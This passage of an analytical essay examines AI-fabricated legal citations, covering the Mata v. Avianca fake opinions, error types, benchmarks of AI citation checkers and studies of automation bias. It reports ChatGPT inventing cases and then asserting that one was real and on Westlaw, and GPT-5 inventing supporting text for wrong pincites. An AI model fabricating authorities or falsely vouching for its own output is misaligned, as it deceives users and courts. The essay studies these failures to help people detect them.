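The problem with the list of judges on *Varghese* takes more knowledge to spot. The list names Adalberto Jordan, Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham. All three are real federal appeals judges, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit. A litigator who regularly read Eleventh Circuit opinions might notice this, but it would not prove the opinion was fake, because appeals courts borrow judges from one another. A real opinion would normally have a footnote identifying him as a visiting judge.

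The change from one kind of bankruptcy to another is also ambiguous. Anish Varghese files under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the debtor's property to pay creditors, as a tactical response to losing in the lower court. Later he is in Chapter 13, in which a person with a regular income repays debts under a plan. A careful reader can see that the number has changed, but needs to know some bankruptcy law to tell whether it matters. Debtors can convert a case from one chapter to the other, but a real opinion would explain the change.

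A bankruptcy lawyer would find it stranger that the passenger, Anish Varghese, is bankrupt at all. The automatic stay protects a debtor from being sued. It would not have stopped Varghese from suing the airline, so his bankruptcy gives no reason to extend his deadline. The airline has also gone bankrupt, in China, which at least resembles Mata's situation. But the opinion mixes the two bankruptcies together, and Castel called its procedural history nearly nonsensical.

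*Miller* is the clearest test of aviation knowledge. It concerns a real accident, the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585. The opinion applies the Warsaw Convention, which covers international travel, but the flight was domestic, from Denver to Colorado Springs. The opinion also has United filing for bankruptcy in December 1992. Castel found no record of a United bankruptcy around that time, though the airline did file ten years later.

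One giveaway required no knowledge of law or aviation. Willison, who describes himself as "very much not a lawyer," noticed that the first five exhibits were scans of ChatGPT screenshots, with the program's down arrow visible. ChatGPT was a few months old in April 2023, and a judge who had never used it could easily have missed the arrow.

A reader can find the remaining flaws only by looking up the references. The docket number given for *Varghese*, 18-13694, belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the page reference given for *Varghese* falls in the middle of a decision by the Washington, D.C., appeals court. Castel also looked up the precedents that *Varghese* cites. The table lists *Varghese* and six of those precedents, with what is actually printed at each reference.

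| Citation | What is printed there | Is the court right? |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) | No |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) | Yes |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) | Yes |
| *Hyatt*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders in other cases | Yes |
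| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014) | Yes |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) | No |
| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) | No |

The year is right in at least six of the seven rows, as one would expect from a model that has learned which volumes belong to which years. The court is right in four, which is more surprising because the Federal Reporter prints decisions from thirteen appeals courts. Perhaps the model had stored parts of real citations and attached the wrong names to them. A lawyer who knew the conventions well enough to check that volume, court and year agreed would have found nothing wrong with *Holliday* or *Zaunbrecher*, but would have seen the problem at once by opening the volume.

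Other precedents cited in *Varghese* are real, with correct names and references, but do not support the decision. For example, *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat* on the bankruptcy stay, but that case is about penalties for misconduct by lawyers.

Small mistakes alone are weak evidence that a decision is fake, since genuine legal documents often contain them. The heading of LoDuca's brief gives the client's name as "Roberta" Mata. In his April order, Castel set a deadline in 2022 instead of 2023, and in his May order he cited *J.D. v. Azar* as "A.D. v Azar," though a reader who follows that citation still finds the right case.

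### The failed search

Schwartz did lack knowledge of the field. He had practiced for about thirty years, but by his account only in state court. His lawyers wrote that he had tried to research a federal bankruptcy issue "with which he was completely unfamiliar." This explains much of what happened on March 1, because the quotation looked right and most of its faults concerned federal practice, aviation law or bankruptcy law.

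He also did some checking, but of the wrong things. According to Lee's notes, Schwartz testified that the citation looked legitimate and that he had looked up the judge. Jordan, the supposed author of *Varghese*, is a real Eleventh Circuit judge, so that search would have reassured him. In a later declaration, Schwartz listed the judges' names, case captions and detailed facts among the reasons the cases had seemed reliable.

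But Schwartz also looked for *Varghese* itself. He told Castel that he knew of free websites where anyone could enter a citation and read the decision, and that he had tried and failed to find the full text. His testimony suggests that he searched before the March brief, but Castel noted that Schwartz could have meant the April filing. Either way, Schwartz gave the court *Varghese* after failing to find it, and did not mention the failure.

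He explained that he took ChatGPT for a "super search engine" with access to sources he lacked. For someone who believes that, failing to find a case elsewhere is weak evidence that the case is fake. He told Castel he had thought the case might be unpublished, on appeal, or hard to get. The confusing text did not alarm him either. *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing* (Neumeister, 2023) reports that he assumed he was seeing excerpts from different parts of a longer opinion.

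Knowing what a citation means would have ruled out most of those excuses. "925 F.3d 1339" refers to a printed page in the Federal Reporter, so the decision cannot be unpublished, and an appeal would not remove it from the volume. When Castel put this to him, Schwartz said he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department." Castel did not believe that a litigator of thirty years could make that mistake, although it has some basis in New York, where the state's own appeals court has a Third Department. Moments later, Schwartz agreed that the abbreviation stood for the third series of the Federal Reporter. If Castel was right, Schwartz knew enough to see that his explanations could not be true.

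Schwartz's explanation also became weaker each time someone failed to find the cases. By mid-March, the other side's lawyers had reported that they could not find them. Schwartz admitted that by mid-April he understood the court could not find them either. *Varghese* could be real only if a published federal appeals court decision was missing from every source lawyers and judges use to find such decisions, and available only through a chatbot. Castel concluded that Schwartz had recognized a high probability that the case did not exist and had avoided finding out.

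At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his May affidavit, Schwartz cited this exchange as a reason he had trusted the cases. In June, he said that he had asked only after Castel's May 4 order, when he already suspected the answer would be false. Castel counted the changing story against him. In either version, the exchange could not verify the case, because the answer came from the same tool that had produced the citation. His lawyer said at the hearing that there had been no disclaimers, but by late May, when Willison looked, every page of ChatGPT had a footer warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

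LoDuca's case has less to do with knowledge, since he did not look for even the obvious flaws. He had been admitted to the Manhattan federal court since 1989, according to Lee's notes, and had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. He reviewed the brief for "flow" and large grammatical errors. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that he said at the hearing that he had read none of the cases and had done nothing to make sure they existed. In April he signed an affidavit that Schwartz had carried into his office, with the copies attached. Castel pointed out that the opening passages of *Varghese* alone would have shown him that it made no sense.

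Even lawyers who knew the cases were fake made a mistake with them. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm filed a brief on sanctions that included three of the invented cases in its table of authorities, the list of precedents a brief relies on. They noticed the mistake themselves and promptly corrected it.

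## Which errors a lookup finds and which need a reader who knows the law

Charlotin's database entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. The count of fabricated cases is presumably higher than the six Castel named in May because the fake opinions cited other fake ones. Anyone with Westlaw could have exposed the ten fabricated cases by typing in the citations. That search would not have exposed the seven misrepresented decisions, because they exist, and somebody had to read them to find out what they decided.

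### Five kinds of error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort the errors they found in court filings into five types. The simplest is a case that does not exist. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)," which matches no known decision. To catch this, a checker needs a good database and little knowledge beyond how to search it. Errors in citing statutes can be even easier to catch. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal tasks, gives the example of a reference to Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260. A lawyer who uses the code would see the error at once, and anyone else could find it by checking the number of the last article.

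In a mismatched citation, the name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, 2019 WL 1396975, as a ruling of the state's Superior Court. Westlaw assigned that number to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. A lookup exposes the mismatch but not its cause, which may be a typing error in a genuine reference. The California Court of Appeal (2025) allowed for this possibility when it demanded an explanation for four citations in a brief. The volume and page numbers led to cases with other names, and the cited pages did not support the brief's points. The court also found real cases with the names in the brief, but those did not support the points either. A typing error was therefore unlikely, but the court had to read both the cited pages and the cases with matching names to reach that conclusion.

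A wrong pincite sends the reader to the right case but the wrong page. People made this mistake long before ChatGPT. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, for example, cites page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision for something on page 68. A checker has to open a version of the opinion that shows the printed page numbers. If the brief quotes the opinion, the checker only has to match the words, but if it paraphrases, the checker has to understand both passages. Being one page off does little harm, but without any usable page number, a judge has to search the whole opinion. A federal court in Ohio warned one lawyer that it would disregard case citations that lacked pincites.

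A word search can easily expose a misquotation that a reader would have little reason to suspect. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, a phrase about the courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct." A search shows that the quotation is not in the opinion. Legal knowledge alone might not have exposed the error, because *Chambers* is a leading decision on that power and the words sound right to a lawyer who remembers the case. Knowing the conventions for quotation does help in interpreting the search results. Lawyers may alter a quotation if they mark the change with brackets or ellipses, and a plain search will miss a quotation altered this way.

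The hardest error to detect is misrepresented authority. A defense lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show the precise content and origin of the statements. The decision is real, but it contains nothing about identifying the speaker's defamatory words in a complaint. A checker has to read the opinion and understand what it decided to discover this. Opinions often describe the losing side's arguments at length and include remarks not needed for the result, and a sentence from either can look like a statement of the law.

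Even an accurate account of the holding may not be enough, because the decision may come from a court that the judge does not have to follow, or a later ruling may have weakened it. One brief that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 federal appeals decision, and adds that the court later vacated its own judgment "on other grounds." If the lawyer had left out that note, the name, page and holding would still have been correct. CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law, so a reader would have needed a citator to find the later ruling, and legal judgment to decide how much weight the original reasoning still carries.

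A single filing can mix these errors. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026), Jeffrey Kotchka, who had no lawyer, challenged a ruling on his mother's estate. According to Kiowa County Press' *Citing fake AI-generated cases can get you sanctioned, no matter your intent*, six of the eight citations in his brief were deficient, but only two of the cases did not exist. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed the other four, which cited real cases but gave the wrong pages or credited the cases with rules or facts they do not contain.

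Demir counts 933 matters involving misrepresentation out of 2,203, which suggests that it is common across the database. The count is probably low, because a failed search is enough to expose an invented case, while someone has to read a real case to notice that it has been misrepresented. But lawyers were stretching precedents long before AI, so a misrepresented case is weaker evidence of AI use than an invented one. Professional research tools do not remove the problem. Demir describes an October 2026 ruling on filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

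### Legal warrant

The five types describe what can go wrong between a sentence and its citation. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is too narrow, and that researchers should judge legal AI by whether its claims have "legal warrant." A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

- it exists
- it supports the claim
- it applies to the situation, including the right jurisdiction and stage of the case
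- it is current on the relevant date
- it has the legal status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an AI system whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule that does set a 30-day limit for appeals. But the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the answer on day 40 would give up an appeal that was still possible. The opposite mistake would be worse, because someone who had lost to a private company and waited 60 days would be too late to appeal.

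A lookup or a quick comparison of the rule with the answer would confirm the citation. To find the error, the checker has to know, or find out, that the deadline depends on who the opponent is. The exception is in the 30-day rule itself, but a reader looking only for the number 30 would probably stop there.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways warrant can fail. The five types in *Who Checks the Citations?* fit roughly into two of them: nonexistent sources and real sources that do not support the claim. The other six include law from the wrong place, outdated law, and agreement with a false assumption in the user's question.

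No one knows how often AI systems make these further errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on six questions with three answers each, and they wrote all 18 answers themselves. They designed every answer that applied a default rule to cite a real source on the right topic. The test shows that a person can label these failures separately from fake citations, but Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that it cannot show how common the failures are. They add that their proposal would matter less if the extra labels rarely changed the ranking of AI systems.

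Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, such as a binding decision that the draft never mentions. A checker can compare a misstated holding with the opinion, but nothing in the draft points to a missing case. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, mentions a judge in that state who considers omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, because they ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appeals courts. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to do the research again. That seems right for everyone except a specialist who already knows the controlling decision and will notice that it is missing.

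### How well software checks citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of holdings written by older language models, which they checked in Westlaw, finding only 42 correct. They ran the AI checkers on 390 of these 1,300 items. The checkers could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web and read opinions.

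The table gives recall, the share of real errors found, for two of the systems. The last row gives precision, the share of flagged items that were real errors. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for running its models as agents.

| Error | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
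| Misrepresented authority | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| **All errors (recall)** | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| **Precision** | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Suppose a set of excerpts like these contains 100 real errors. GPT-5 finds about 84 of them, but only 40.8% of its alarms are real, so it raises about 207 alarms in total (84.4 ÷ 0.408), and about 120 of those are false. Claude Code finds about 63 errors and raises about 20 false alarms, so its user has far fewer alarms to check but gets no warning of the other 37 errors.

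The result for nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used reporters that do not exist to make sure the planted citations were false. One example was "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183." The *California Reporter* has only reached its third series, so a California lawyer could reject that citation on sight. The citation for *Varghese* used a real reporter, but looking it up leads to a different case. That makes it a mismatch, and GPT-5 also found all the mismatches in the test.

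False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. Suppose the same amount of text contains 10 errors instead of 100, and the checker raises false alarms at the same rate on correct material. GPT-5 would then find about 8 errors among about 130 alarms, so about 6% of its alarms would point to actual errors, compared with about 24% for Claude Code.

Somebody has to judge those alarms, and a second lookup will not always settle whether a citation is real. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 others in other ways, such as finding another opinion that cited the same reference. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 citations in the briefs the researchers collected, mostly ones with Westlaw or Lexis numbers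 instead of a printed volume and page.

A failed search therefore proves more for some kinds of citation than for others. If CourtListener has no record of a "WL" number, the case may well be real, so the checker should try Westlaw before accusing anyone. A failed search for an F.3d citation, like the one for *Varghese*, is much stronger evidence of a fake.

Other alarms pointed to real but harmless errors. GPT-5 flagged more than ten slips that experienced appeals lawyers had made and overlooked in the original briefs, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. A person still has to decide whether a wrong letter is a typing error or a reason to distrust the whole brief.

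Both systems were weakest at detecting wrong pincites. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blame limited access to page numbers, which often appear only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the AI agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, so they did not have to find it. He introduced errors by either replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or changing only the page number. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in citations from court opinions and 52% to 83% in citations from briefs.

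In one example, a court had quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context." Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the opinion describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, followed by a sentence that is not there. GPT-5 invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses that Verma examined. A lawyer who reads only the software's explanation would be reassured, so someone still needs to read the page itself.

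Verma's figures may be somewhat too harsh. Three legal analysts agreed with his labels only 84% to 88% of the time, and a nearby page of the same opinion sometimes supports the same point. Both tests also predate the newest models, including GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The latest OpenAI model in Verma's test was GPT-5.4.

### The witnesses in the New Mexico appeal

All these checks compare a filing with published law, so they can't catch invented claims about what happened at trial. On September 9, 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe defense lawyer, in contempt over a brief appealing Oscar Sandoval's murder conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary."

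Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports, from the court's order, that the brief described testimony from four people who did not exist, including an Officer Michelle Amarillo. The brief also attributed invented testimony to real people, claiming that Danny Stanton said Sandoval had threatened him and that Mariah Chavez described the shooter's clothing and appearance. The invented threats made Aarons's own client look worse.

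The court fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary case ends. It also struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so Sandoval's appeal has to start again with a new lawyer.

A Westlaw search could not have exposed Officer Amarillo, but a search of the trial transcript for her name would have done so in seconds. The testimony falsely attributed to real witnesses was harder to find, because Stanton's name would have turned up and a checker would have had to read what he said. Anyone who had sat through the trial, including a juror with no legal training, could have caught both errors, because doing so required knowledge of the case rather than of the law.

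Aarons had the transcript but told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings," according to *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026). He also told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate, so he may have failed to check partly because he didn't know he needed to. His brief to the New Mexico Supreme Court also contained legal errors, misrepresenting two of that court's own decisions, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

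The case is unusual for its invented witnesses, but other cases also contain errors about the record. Charlotin's entry for *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland case from January 2026, lists one fabricated and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. More such errors seem likely if lawyers use AI to work through long case records. The 17 public defense professionals interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saw the most promise for AI in that task.

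### If the checkers improve

Better software could plausibly soon find some errors in a brief without help from anyone with legal expertise. Checking a name, a reference or an exact quotation only requires comparing one text with another, and GPT-5 already found every nonexistent and mismatched case in the benchmark. Many of its misses also had mundane causes. About 37% occurred because it reached its limit of 30 steps before it had verified the citation, and another 31% because it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit and a Westlaw subscription would probably fix a good share of these.

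Judging whether a cited page supports a claim is a different task from looking up a citation, and models have improved at it unevenly. When Verma let GPT-5.4 reason at length, it caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 49%, with slightly fewer false alarms. But Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Verma also told the models to check that the cited page itself supported the claim. This stricter instruction made GPT-5.4 with reasoning flag more citations, both wrong and correct. It caught 73% of the wrong pages, but it also flagged 20% of the correct citations, up from 13%.

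Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest models from late 2026, and they may do much better. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a cheap OpenAI model that returns probabilities instead of text, still chose a wrong holding in 61% of Demir's questions that had no correct option, but this is weak evidence about larger models that have time to reason and can read the opinions.

Lawyers do not always agree on whether a case supports a claim, so even a perfect reader could not settle every citation. When Verma's three analysts each judged the same ten citations from briefs, they were unanimous on eight. A checker can flag a doubtful citation, but someone has to decide whether the argument fairly extends the precedent or misstates it. Software might eventually make that decision as well as most lawyers do, but a user without legal knowledge would have to take its answer on trust.

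A checker also needs the right material to compare against. With only the New Mexico brief and a case-law database, it could have flagged the brief's use of *Lopez* and *Manus* but would have had no grounds to flag the reference to Officer Amarillo. It could probably have flagged that reference too if someone had thought to supply the transcript and ask for the check.

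## What experiments show about expertise and catching AI errors

Software can flag a doubtful citation, but a person still has to decide whether the flag is right. Court records are a poor guide to how well people do this because they mostly contain failures. Researchers can test this skill in an experiment by giving people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and counting how often they can tell which are wrong.

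### Suspicion, checking and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using chatbots and other AI tools. They separate three steps that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Checking is comparing the answer with another source, which may or may not expose an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision. People can be skeptical of an answer and still use it, or reject it without checking it.

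The most obvious benefit of knowing the subject is that it helps people suspect an error. Avianca's lawyers became suspicious because they did not recognize any of the cases. Knowing the tool can also raise suspicion, since someone who knows that language models invent citations has a reason to doubt every citation from a chatbot, even one that looks perfect.

To check an AI's answer, a person has to know where to look and what the result means, as Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* showed. Whether people rely on the answer also depends on things other than knowledge. Schwartz compiled copies of the cases even after he understood that the court could not find them, and knowing more aviation law would not have prevented that.

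Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining suspicion. So when experts follow wrong advice less often than novices, the experiment usually can't show whether they noticed the errors or just trust the machine less.

### Telling wrong answers from right ones

Someone who rejects every AI answer will catch every error, so the share of errors caught is not enough to measure skill. Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), which also counts false alarms:

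d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here, hits are the share of wrong answers a person flags, and false alarms are the share of right answers they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

In an invented example, one reader flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.7. Another flags 50% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.25. A d′ of zero means that a reader flags right and wrong answers equally often.

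Suppose the weaker reader then sees a warning that AI makes mistakes, and starts flagging 70% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. This reader catches more errors than before, but d′ is still about 0.25, because the warning has made the reader more suspicious of all answers without improving their ability to tell wrong ones from right ones.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In another, warnings made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-written misinformation influenced them as much as before. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving their ability to find errors in three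 kinds of task.

Catching invented citations, though, does not require high sensitivity. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so a lawyer can search a database for every one to see whether it exists. Sensitivity matters more when checking takes longer, as when someone must read a long opinion to see whether it supports a claim.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The clearest evidence on experience comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had written the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

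| Radiologists | Correct readings, right suggestion | Correct readings, wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that measured accuracy only on those cases would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many readings right as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half wrong.

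This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The size of the effect would probably be different in a real clinic, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the readings.

The bias may also apply to advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Similarly, LoDuca trusted Schwartz and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, and neither lawyer caught the fabricated citations before they were filed.

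Experts can also miss things because an AI missed them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, someone reviewing an AI-drafted brief that omits a binding decision may be less likely to think of that decision than someone writing the brief from scratch.

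### Physicians and language models

Unlike a mammogram score, a language model's answer can come with an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of that explanation affects accuracy. They gave 20 real cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning.

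| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five | 65% (top item) | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. These figures may overstate the model's influence, since a radiologist could reach the same wrong diagnosis alone. GPT-4 also made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format, and the mistakes at the top of the lists may have been more tempting.

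Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. They may have improved mainly by accepting more of the correct diagnoses. More accurate advice could also explain part of the gain. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice, but not when they compared only cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

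Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't fully protect people from being misled by them either. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all finished a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions. The others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

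*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with different levels of experience. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. Seven had just finished residency, seven were senior physicians in other fields, and 14 were blood specialists at two levels of seniority. Each physician gave a diagnosis alone, another after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

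Working alone, the specialists did significantly better than the others. After everyone had seen the suggestions, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The less experienced physicians had improved, while the specialists, who had started high, had changed little. But when the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians rarely improved, and reading the reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues put "no change" and "got worse" in one category, so the result does not show how often physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestions, or whether specialists did so less often.

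Both groups can also do worse by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, with half of the physicians using GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

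### Tutors who distrusted everything

Experts who reject good advice can look better at catching errors than they are. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means praising the student's effort on something specific. Forty-seven were trained tutors, and the other 48 came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. All of them first took a short lesson on effective praise. In each set of 20 questions with AI help, GPT-4 labeled the praise as effective or not, and four of the labels were wrong.

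The table gives the results for questions with a label and no explanation. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with an AI label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the label was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the label was right | about 21% | about 13% |
| d′ for telling wrong labels from right ones | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

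Tutors followed wrong labels less often than non-tutors did (third row), but they also rejected more of the right ones. They disagreed with the AI more often in general, and their sensitivity was no higher, so the third row is not good evidence that expertise protects people. Their sensitivity may have been no higher because tutoring had not taught them how to answer these questions. Without AI, they did no better at the task than the non-tutors, who came from the internet (top row). The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39.

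The non-tutors were slightly more accurate because the AI was right four times in five and every question counted the same. In a court filing, a lawyer who wrongly doubts a real citation loses the time it takes to look it up, but one who trusts a fake citation can be sanctioned. Someone with the tutors' general distrust would probably do better in court than in this experiment, as long as the distrust led to checking.

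Chen and colleagues also tested written explanations, which made people follow wrong labels more often. The tutors' error rate on those questions rose from 66% to 75%. Blanchard and colleagues report a similar result for the general public. In one experiment, explanations alone increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without giving the reader a source to check.

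### Graders who kept their own scores

Experts did better when they had formed their own view before seeing the AI's. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. After scoring each video alone, participants saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement, and could change their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but didn't tell them that 26 of those scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the original.

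The graders disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but 29% of those off by two.

Yet the planted errors rarely misled the graders. After seeing a planted error, the graders changed 21% of their scores, and only 17% of those changes went toward the planted score. That is roughly 11 of 312 ratings. When the AI was right, they changed a similar share of their scores, 17%. Their accuracy improved somewhat in the second round, but nobody tested whether a second look without AI would have done the same.

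The difference between what the graders noticed and what misled them matters in legal work. A lawyer who researches a question before consulting a chatbot has an answer to compare with its reply. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the cases themselves, so he had no such answer.

Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that a grader could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. However, a biology video contained a naturally occurring error of this kind, the claim that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, a stage of meiosis. Cells actually copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 graders accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. Being experts in teaching did not make the graders experts in biology, just as thirty years in New York's state courts had not made Schwartz an expert in federal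 bankruptcy law.

### People who cannot judge the answer

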